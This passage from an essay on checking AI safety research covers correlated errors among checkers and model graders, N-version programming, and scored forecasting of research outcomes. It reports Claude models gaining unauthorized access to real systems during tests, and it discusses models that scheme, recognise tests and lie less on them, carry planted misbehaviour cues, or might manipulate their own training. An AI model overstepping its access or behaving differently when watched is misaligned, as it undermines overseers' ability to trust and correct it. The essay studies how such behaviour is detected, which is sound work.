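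Those 43 runs are enough to show that the behavior was common under these conditions. The observed rate is 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%. Showing this is much easier than bounding a one-in-a-million risk, and the result would refute a claim that the model never goes beyond its instructions.

Rarer incidents are harder to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth while gathering material for METR, in transcripts from tests with internet access that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts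 that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works, but four is a very small sample. By the exact version of the zero-failure formula, a search that misses up to 53% of such incidents would still find all four at least 5% of the time. The 481 million transcripts also can't be used as n in that formula to estimate how often models break into real systems, because in many of them the model probably had no way to reach a real system.

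People also disagreed about what the incidents meant. The models in these four cases had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. People who agreed that a model had entered a real system could therefore still disagree about whether it would do so knowingly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled this better.

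Air safety investigators can learn which near-misses tend to precede crashes because they have crashes to study. There have been no AI takeovers, so researchers can't learn in the same way which incidents tend to precede one. An increase in unsanctioned actions by AI systems is a good reason for concern, but nobody knows how to convert it into a probability of catastrophe. Near-misses can still change what developers do. Cotra reports that after a series of them in 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some of their training to improve safety.

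Researchers can also get outcomes without a catastrophe by deliberately planting flaws in models, as in the auditing experiments, and they can check whether further training removes those flaws. But the models have to be weak enough to study safely, so researchers must judge how much the results reveal about an accidental flaw in a superhuman system. In its report, Anthropic concludes from its experience with deliberately bad training only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

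### Certifying what nobody can test

Other fields approve dangerous systems without testing them to destruction. Nuclear engineers, for example, estimate the risk of an accident by measuring how often individual pumps and valves fail, then working out which combinations of failures would cause one. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 1,000 uses, both will fail together once in a million uses, provided that no single cause disables both. Engineers can check the component failure rates against outcomes, but they have to use judgment to decide whether the list of combinations is complete and the failures are independent.

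A well-tested theory can also replace a dangerous experiment. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it, so the reaction would die out. Another commenter on Griffin's note pointed out that the Army had to trust the physicists on this, and that governments and company executives may have to do the same with an alignment solution they can't follow.

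The physicists were right, but good theories can leave something out. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. The actual figure was about 15 million tons, largely because the scientists had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly contribute to the explosion.

AI researchers have no theory of a model's behavior that is as reliable as the physics behind either calculation, and they can't divide a model into parts with known failure rates. But they can estimate failure rates for the safeguards around it. For example, a red team can attempt sabotage many times in a test environment and count how often a monitor misses it. If the monitor misses 1% of attempts and a second check also misses 1%, only one attempt in 10,000 should get past both, provided the two checks fail independently.

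## Independence between the checker and the system checked

Checkers often fail together, so several of them may catch few more errors than one. Suppose three checkers look for errors in research papers, and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the errors, or one in 1,000. Now suppose that 5% of errors are of a kind that none of the three can see. Each checker still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the other errors. The share that gets past all three is

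0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about one error in 20. Adding a fourth checker with the same blind spot would hardly change this. Testing the checkers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each misses 10% in both cases.

A checker can also miss the same errors as the author. If a model corrects 90% of its errors as it writes, the remaining 10% are the ones it failed to detect, and a copy of the same model will probably miss most of those too.

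A checker's dependence on the system it checks can be technical, intellectual or institutional. Technical dependence comes from shared weights, training data or code, as when a model grades its own answers. Intellectual dependence comes from shared assumptions and methods. For example, two teams with no code in common might both assume that a model's lies about cars predict its lies about anything else. Institutional dependence comes from who pays the checker, grants it access and decides what it may publish.

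### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several people separately write programs for the same job, and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple missile-defense system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

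Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same test about 127 times, according to a reanalysis in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults involved more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, more than one student made a mistake in the code that determines whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to do this is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. These students forgot one of the two cases.

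Knight and Leveson didn't attribute the shared failures to the specification, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than calculations that assume independence predict, not that it is useless.

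*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Five agent systems, running various models, produced 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faulty programs used the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which is often smaller. Programs in different languages also failed on the same tests. Of the 146 such pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 81 had exactly the same set of failed tests.

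Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program had 10,469 failures, more than half of all the individual failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173 each. Voting is very good at removing one program's unusual mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

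### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models also share mistakes when they answer questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among the three wrong options. Some of the difference may arise because certain wrong answers are more tempting, perhaps to people as well. Whatever the reason, a checker that makes the same mistake as the system it checks won't catch it. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

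A standard formula converts this similarity into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent judges. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.56, or about 1.8.

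Adding weaker models increased independence but didn't always improve the verdict, because a checker that makes different mistakes is useful only if it doesn't make too many. A group of eleven strong and weak models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, yet its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

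*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine somewhat older models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the nine models' votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Panels of people were about twice as independent as the models. However, the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

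The difference between models and people is even larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

### Graders that favor similar models

A grader without an answer key tends to accept any answer that matches its own. If it would make the same mistake as the model it is grading, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. Models similar to the grader can therefore get inflated scores even when the answers are anonymous.

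In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. The more similar a model's mistakes were to the grader's, the higher the score the grader tended to give it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is because better models tend to resemble good graders, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the same questions and the Llama model 51%.

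Graders may also favor their own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this bias even when the criteria were entirely objective. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark a failed test as passed for its own code as for unrelated models' code. Such errors were rare, since 97% of its verdicts on code were right. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations by more subjective criteria, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of graders reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

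Some of the apparent self-preference may just be uncertainty. A model that can't solve a problem is often bad at judging answers to it, so it may pick its own wrong answer by guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the grader's own wrong answer with another model's and checking whether the grader favored it just as often. Only about half of the earlier findings they re-examined remained statistically significant. This is good evidence that self-preference doesn't explain every biased score, but a grader that guesses on hard problems is still a poor check on answers to those problems.

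### Ten papers with one assumption

To illustrate their warning about overlapping evidence, Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an AI agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If an assessor treats the papers as independent, the risk looks very low. But all ten might rely on the same theory of how models behave, in which case an error in that theory would undermine all of them.

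Suppose a safe model gets a reassuring result from every paper's test. A scheming model gets one half the time if the paper's assumption is true, and always if it is false. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being false, and the assessor begins with a 50% probability that the model is scheming. After ten reassuring results, the probabilities are:

| | Chance that a scheming model gets all ten results | Probability that the model is scheming |
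|---|---|---|
| Ten separate assumptions | 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025 | 0.25% |
| One shared assumption | 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101 | 9.2% |

Each paper is equally strong whether the papers share an assumption or rely on separate ones, and on its own would lower the probability of scheming from 50% to about 35%. No paper contains a mistake, but an assessor who wrongly treats the assumptions as separate will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 36. A thousand more papers with the same assumption couldn't bring the probability below about 9%, but a single experiment that cut the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 1% would bring it to about 1%.

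Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI-generated research. Agents may share weights and training data, and those trained with the same reward model may inherit its biases. Agents can also produce far more papers, which makes the connections harder to trace. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal these connections. If someone tosses two fair coins, the statements "the first is heads", "the second is heads" and "the coins match" are independent in pairs, but any two determine the third.

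A checker can also suddenly become dependent on the system it checks. Many papers might safely assume that current models can't manipulate their own training. If the next model can, all of those papers' conclusions could fail at once.

However, agents that share weights don't always reach the same conclusion. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 Claude Code agents separately tested six hypotheses about financial markets on the same data and disagreed about as much as human research teams do. Most of the disagreement came from a few choices of method, and agents that chose the same method got similar results. If all 150 had preferred one method, they would have agreed closely whether or not that method was right.

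### A rerun and a second opinion

Dependence harms outcome checks and expert review differently. An outsider can usefully rerun an outcome check even if they share all the original team's views. If the team miscounted the lies in the car-seller benchmark or invented the result, a rerun will probably expose it.

A second opinion helps only if it could have differed from the first. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first, the two will probably agree whether the paper is right or wrong.

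Later work on the 1986 experiment shows how outsiders can check an outcome. Forty years later, Ron and colleagues could follow the published specification, and Shape of Code could recalculate the expected failures from the published figures. Ron and colleagues also write that 24 of the original programs failed at least once, but the original table shows 21. Anyone can resolve this discrepancy by counting, whatever they think of N-version programming.

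Rerunning a program does not check whether the success criterion was right or whether the conclusion follows from the result, and if the program is faulty, the rerun will reproduce the fault. Assumptions shared by the checker and the system therefore affect what people conclude from an outcome check, and in expert review they also affect the verdict.

### Ways to make checks more independent

With AI, writing a second implementation takes much less work. A second implementation helps most if it uses a different method or a separately written specification, since changing only the model or the programming language may leave the same misunderstanding in place. Teams can also treat disagreement between programs as a warning instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, which turned red if the programs disagreed. A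 research team could similarly withhold a result until it understood why two programs gave different answers. Comparing programs won't catch a fault that both share, and separate faults can occasionally coincide, as they did when the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture passed two proof checkers.

Held-out data protects against researchers fitting a method to the test. It gives less protection against flaws in how people collected or labeled the data, because the held-out questions often come from the same source as the rest. It also stops being held out if researchers keep using scores on it to choose between methods.

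Researchers can measure shared blind spots by giving all their checkers the same examples with trusted labels, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. With 100 planted errors, the three checkers in the opening example would jointly miss about five if they shared the blind spot, and probably none if they were independent. A large dependence can therefore be found with few planted errors, but showing that the joint miss rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 planted errors with no joint misses.

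Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian networks for assessing a large body of research. These diagrams show how the probability of one claim depends on others. An assessor could use one to see how many papers rely on the same theory, but only if somebody has noticed that they do. Basing the assessment on a few key papers instead makes the connections easier to trace but requires trusting whoever chose the papers.

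Outside auditors can reduce institutional dependence, but a company may still control which audits are published. If it could commission five audits and publish only the favorable ones, readers would see unanimous approval even if the auditors had disagreed. Anthropic, for instance, had the right to veto METR's October review but didn't use it. Funding can also weaken independence. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small organizations that can easily become financially dependent on the companies they evaluate.

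*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that auditors may feel pressure if they think future work or access depends on favorable findings. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the companies they audit, and a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. Rules can also make access depend less on a company's goodwill. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that the EU's code of practice says developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give outside evaluators free access for testing.

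Strict rules on financial independence could leave few qualified auditors, because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that develop it. Financial independence also doesn't guarantee other kinds of independence. A government-funded auditor who uses a company's benchmark and model grader will probably repeat the company's mistakes.

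## Turning judgments into predictions that can be scored

An auditor can be completely independent and still have poor judgment. To find out whose judgment is good, people can ask auditors, reviewers and models to predict events and then compare the predictions with what happens.

### From an opinion to a score

Suppose a reviewer says that a new idea for making models more honest is "promising". If the idea fails, the reviewer can say that it was promising but unlucky. The reviewer can turn the opinion into a prediction as follows:

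1. Find an event that is more likely if the opinion is right, such as the method halving the number of lies on a benchmark its inventors haven't seen.
2. Before anyone has the result, write down the rule for deciding whether the event happened, and the date for applying it.
3. Record a probability, say 70%.
4. On that date, apply the rule and score the prediction.

A common choice is the Brier score, where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

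Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. The reviewer's 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the method works and 0.49 if it fails. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so forecasters need to average below 0.25 to show any skill.

Two reviewers might forecast four ideas like this:

| Idea | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Result | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | Worked | 0.04 | 0.16 |
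| 2 | 90% | 60% | Failed | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 20% | 40% | Failed | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 70% | 60% | Worked | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | | 0.245 | 0.21 |

Both reviewers favored the correct outcome on three of the four ideas, but reviewer A has a worse average score because A was confident and wrong about the second idea.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe. If the true probability is q, the expected score for reporting p is

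q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Reviewers get the lowest, and therefore best, expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. A reviewer who believes a prediction is 70% likely to come true but reports 100% to sound impressive raises their expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

Four ideas are far too few to tell which reviewer is better. Even a forecaster who says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time needs about 180 independent questions to show an advantage over someone who always says 50%, at the 95% confidence and 80% power used earlier for chess matches.

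### Registering a plan and forecasting a result

Researchers pre-register an experiment by publishing a plan before they see the data. The plan fixes what they will measure, how they will analyze it and what will count as success, but they don't have to say what they expect to find. Without a plan, a researcher could try ten independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, and have a 40% chance of getting at least one. Chen and colleagues' agents worked under a similar constraint, since they wrote up each method before seeing its score.

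A forecast records what somebody expects, but the researchers can still change the analysis later, so the forecast is much easier to score if they have also registered an analysis plan.

Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) studied bets on replication results in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*. A team based at the University of Hong Kong registered plans to repeat 28 well-known psychology experiments, with a public timestamp on each plan. Other researchers then read the plans and bet on the results, but members of the replication team couldn't. Chandrashekar and colleagues hadn't pre-registered their analysis of the bets, so they advise readers to treat it cautiously.

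### Betting on replications

According to *Ideometrics*, the economist Robin Hanson's 1990 article "Could Gambling Save Science?" proposed "idea futures" for forecasting scientific results. In a typical replication market, a contract pays one token if a finding replicates and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the finding has a 75% chance of replicating expects to profit by buying at 0.60 tokens, and buying pushes the price up. The final price therefore combines the traders' beliefs into a rough estimate of the probability that the finding will replicate.

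Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled four projects covering 103 findings in the social sciences. They counted a price or an average survey answer of at least 50% as a prediction that the finding would replicate:

| Findings from | Number | Replicated | Markets correct | Surveys correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals, 2008 | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
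| Economics journals | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Classic and recent psychology | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The forecasters clearly had some ability to predict which findings would replicate, although in economics they did no better than someone who predicted that everything would. They were also too optimistic, with an average market price of 0.63 when only 49% of the findings replicated. Market prices correlated only slightly better with the outcomes (0.58) than the average survey answers did (0.56).

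Later results are similar or weaker. In the study by Chandrashekar and colleagues, the correlation was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for the survey, and the survey correlation could easily be due to chance. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* reports forecasts for 3,000 papers, but the researchers could check them against only 37 replications. Markets were right 73% of the time and structured group discussions 68%.

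Some of this skill at predicting replication may come from the original paper's p-value, which measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Findings with very low p-values replicate more often. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, the market's opening prices came from a formula based on p-values and classified 76% of the claims correctly. The final prices, after trading, classified 69% correctly. The difference may be luck, but the traders didn't visibly improve on the formula.

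People forecasting a new experiment, unlike those forecasting a replication, have no earlier p-value to use. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* covers 22 new hypotheses in social science and found little evidence that its 39 participants could predict the results. The sample was small, but AI researchers mostly want forecasts about new ideas, so this result is more relevant to them than those from the replication markets.

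Automated forecasters have had mixed results. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that none of three machine systems consistently predicted which claims would replicate. The center then ran a public competition. In the first round, none of the ten teams beat the baseline score of 0.25, where lower scores are better. The center reports that in the second round, the best model from each of 15 teams beat it. The center wants models to score below 0.20 consistently before people rely on them.

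Only eight of 15 teams beat the baseline in the third round, which had just 41 claims. The models still ranked claims fairly well, since 61% of the claims in their top fifth replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. But their probabilities were too high. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had learned to expect the replication rates of earlier rounds, 52% and 55%, but the rate in this round was 46%. A forecaster's record can therefore mislead when the kind of question changes.

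### Predicting which AI idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model could forecast the results of AI experiments. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules, and counted the method that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that searched older papers. On 1,585 new pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, the system picked the winner 77% of the time.

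The comparison with people was much smaller, with 25 experts judging 45 pairs in their own areas. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes per judgment. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the system was right on 29, a difference that could be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues also tested 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, which the model couldn't have seen. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. The system got 21 pairs right, and someone guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

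Without fine-tuning, leading models scored around 50%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. This may be slightly harsh, because the team asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25%.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar results from a model with only 8 billion parameters. After training on pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks, the model scored 77.1% and GPT-5 scored 61.1%. In other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the trained versions scored between 29% and 49% and GPT-5 scored up to 46%. Much of what the small model learned was evidently specific to language research.

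### Citations, awards and missing experiments

A benchmark can show which of two methods scored higher, but not whether either was worth inventing. To test judgments about whether a method was worth inventing, researchers have to pick some other event for those judgments to predict.

*TastyBench* ranks papers by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, over their first 15 months. Models read short descriptions of 38 reinforcement learning papers, without the results, and chose between them in pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were all poor at predicting the ranking. *TastyBench* calls citation velocity a flawed measure because it may reflect the fame of a paper's authors or their access to computing power. The test has no human results for comparison, and because it includes only published papers with at least 20 citations, it doesn't show whether models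 can recognize an idea that will fail.

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a frozen collection of evidence, cuts off its internet access and asks it about later events. One task is to choose which of four new papers will get the most citations. Another is to predict which of four award levels a paper reached, and the best model was right on only 34% of the new papers. Models did much better with more steps to search the evidence, and Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 27% with 15 steps to 56% with 50. But a model grader that read the logs noted luck or guessing in 43% of the successful runs, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of good reasoning.

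A 2026 test scored AI models on whether they could propose the experiments in AI safety papers. Seven models read four papers that had been cut down to their main finding, and each proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. Together, the models proposed all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another, which was about models that misbehave only when a prompt contains certain cues. One unmatched proposal was to have a tester who hadn't seen the training data try to discover such a model's cue. That seems like a good experiment, but it earned no credit because it wasn't in the paper.

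### Limits of scored predictions

These tests all depend on how well the chosen event represents the judgment. A forecaster could become excellent at predicting citations by learning which topics are fashionable. The score would accurately measure this skill, which has little to do with recognizing important research.

Deciding whether an event happened can also take judgment. SCORE, the research program that produced the 3,000 forecasts, applied thirteen definitions of successful replication to the same studies, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. Van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that one original study and one replication with typical sample sizes often don't contain enough information to settle whether the replication succeeded. Choosing a definition in advance makes the forecast scorable, but people can still disagree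 about whether it was the right one.

Forecasters may also influence the result. A researcher who has bet that a method will fail has a reason to tune it carelessly, so the Hong Kong team's members couldn't bet. Forecasts can also affect which experiments are run, as prices do in a decision market. *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* gives prices for 41 experiments but replication outcomes for only 26. If a laboratory tests only the ideas with high forecasts, it will never discover that it wrongly rejected a good one. It could avoid this by also testing a few rejected ideas chosen at random.

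Forecasts about distant events can't be scored in time to help, and forecasts of catastrophe are hard to score at all. The two experts in the earlier example put the risk at 1% and 10%. If nothing happens, they get Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.01, which both look excellent. If the catastrophe happens, the scores come too late to be useful. Forecasters can answer questions about near-misses instead, but their answers are hard to convert into a probability of catastrophe.

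### Training agents to predict experiments

Scored predictions could also be used for training. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system as a reward model to teach an AI system to propose ideas that are likely to succeed. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training alignment agents to predict the results of honesty tests. This might work because an agent that predicts many experiments well may have learned what drives models' behavior, which could also help it predict whether a model will scheme once deployed.

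They object that such training is "no better than your alignment evaluations". Suppose a model lies in 30% of real conversations but only 2% of test conversations, because it recognizes most of the tests. An agent that forecasts a 2% chance of a lie in each test will get an expected Brier score of about 0.02, while one that forecasts the real-conversation rate of 30% will get about 0.10. Training on these scores would favor the first agent, and nobody could detect the problem from the scores.

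The objection doesn't rule out prediction as a way of training agents. An agent that understood the model well might predict 2% for tests and 30% for real use, but its training scores would not be evidence for the 30% figure. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how training generalizes to predict when the skill will carry over, or find better ways to evaluate the hard task itself. They also suggest experiments on completed research with known answers that is too recent for the agents to have seen.

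When Mule and colleagues rewarded a model mainly for correct predictions, one version stopped explaining its answers. After they penalized short responses, it repeated the same three or four sentences before each prediction. Another version often gave superficial reasons, such as that an idea was "more recent" when neither description had a date. A research agent trained this way might forecast well without giving people any reasoning they could check.

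### Alignment disputes that people could bet on now

Researchers could already write scorable questions about several disputes in alignment. They could forecast whether an auditing agent will find an objective that another team has planted, how much a model's behavior changes when it is told it is being tested, or whether a training method that works on a small model will work on one ten times larger. They can't yet write such a question about the claim that a superhuman system would hide its goals, and no forecast can settle how much novelty should count in a review.

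The disagreement about the car-seller benchmark is a good candidate. Some reviewers thought the training had made the model more honest, while another thought it had only made the model evasive. A question to separate these views might read:

> Will the honesty training at least halve the model's rate of untruthful or evasive answers in open conversation? By February 1, 2027, a team that has not seen the training data will write 500 scenarios. In each, the model reads a document containing an unwelcome fact, takes on a role that gives it a reason to hide the fact, and then gets a direct question about it. The team will run the trained and untrained models once on every scenario, with the same settings. Two people who do not know which model wrote an answer will mark whether it states the fact correctly. A third will settle any disagreements. False answers, dodges and refusals all count as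 failures. The question resolves "yes" if the trained model has no more than half as many failures as the untrained model, and otherwise "no". It is void if the untrained model has fewer than 50 failures, or if the team has not published the results by March 31, 2027. Forecasts are due by January 15, 2027. The people who developed the training, wrote the scenarios or marked the answers may not enter. The Brier score will determine the ranking.

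Suppose a reviewer who believes in the training says 80% and the skeptic says 30%. If the answer is yes, their scores are 0.04 and 0.49. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right would favor the believer by 73% to 27%. If the answer is no, the same person would favor the skeptic by 78% to 22%.

Graders will still need some judgment, for example when a model states the fact but buries it in qualifications. A skeptic whose forecast was wrong could also argue that the model recognized the scenarios as tests. The two reviewers could then make a second forecast about whether the improvement will shrink when the scenarios come from real conversations.
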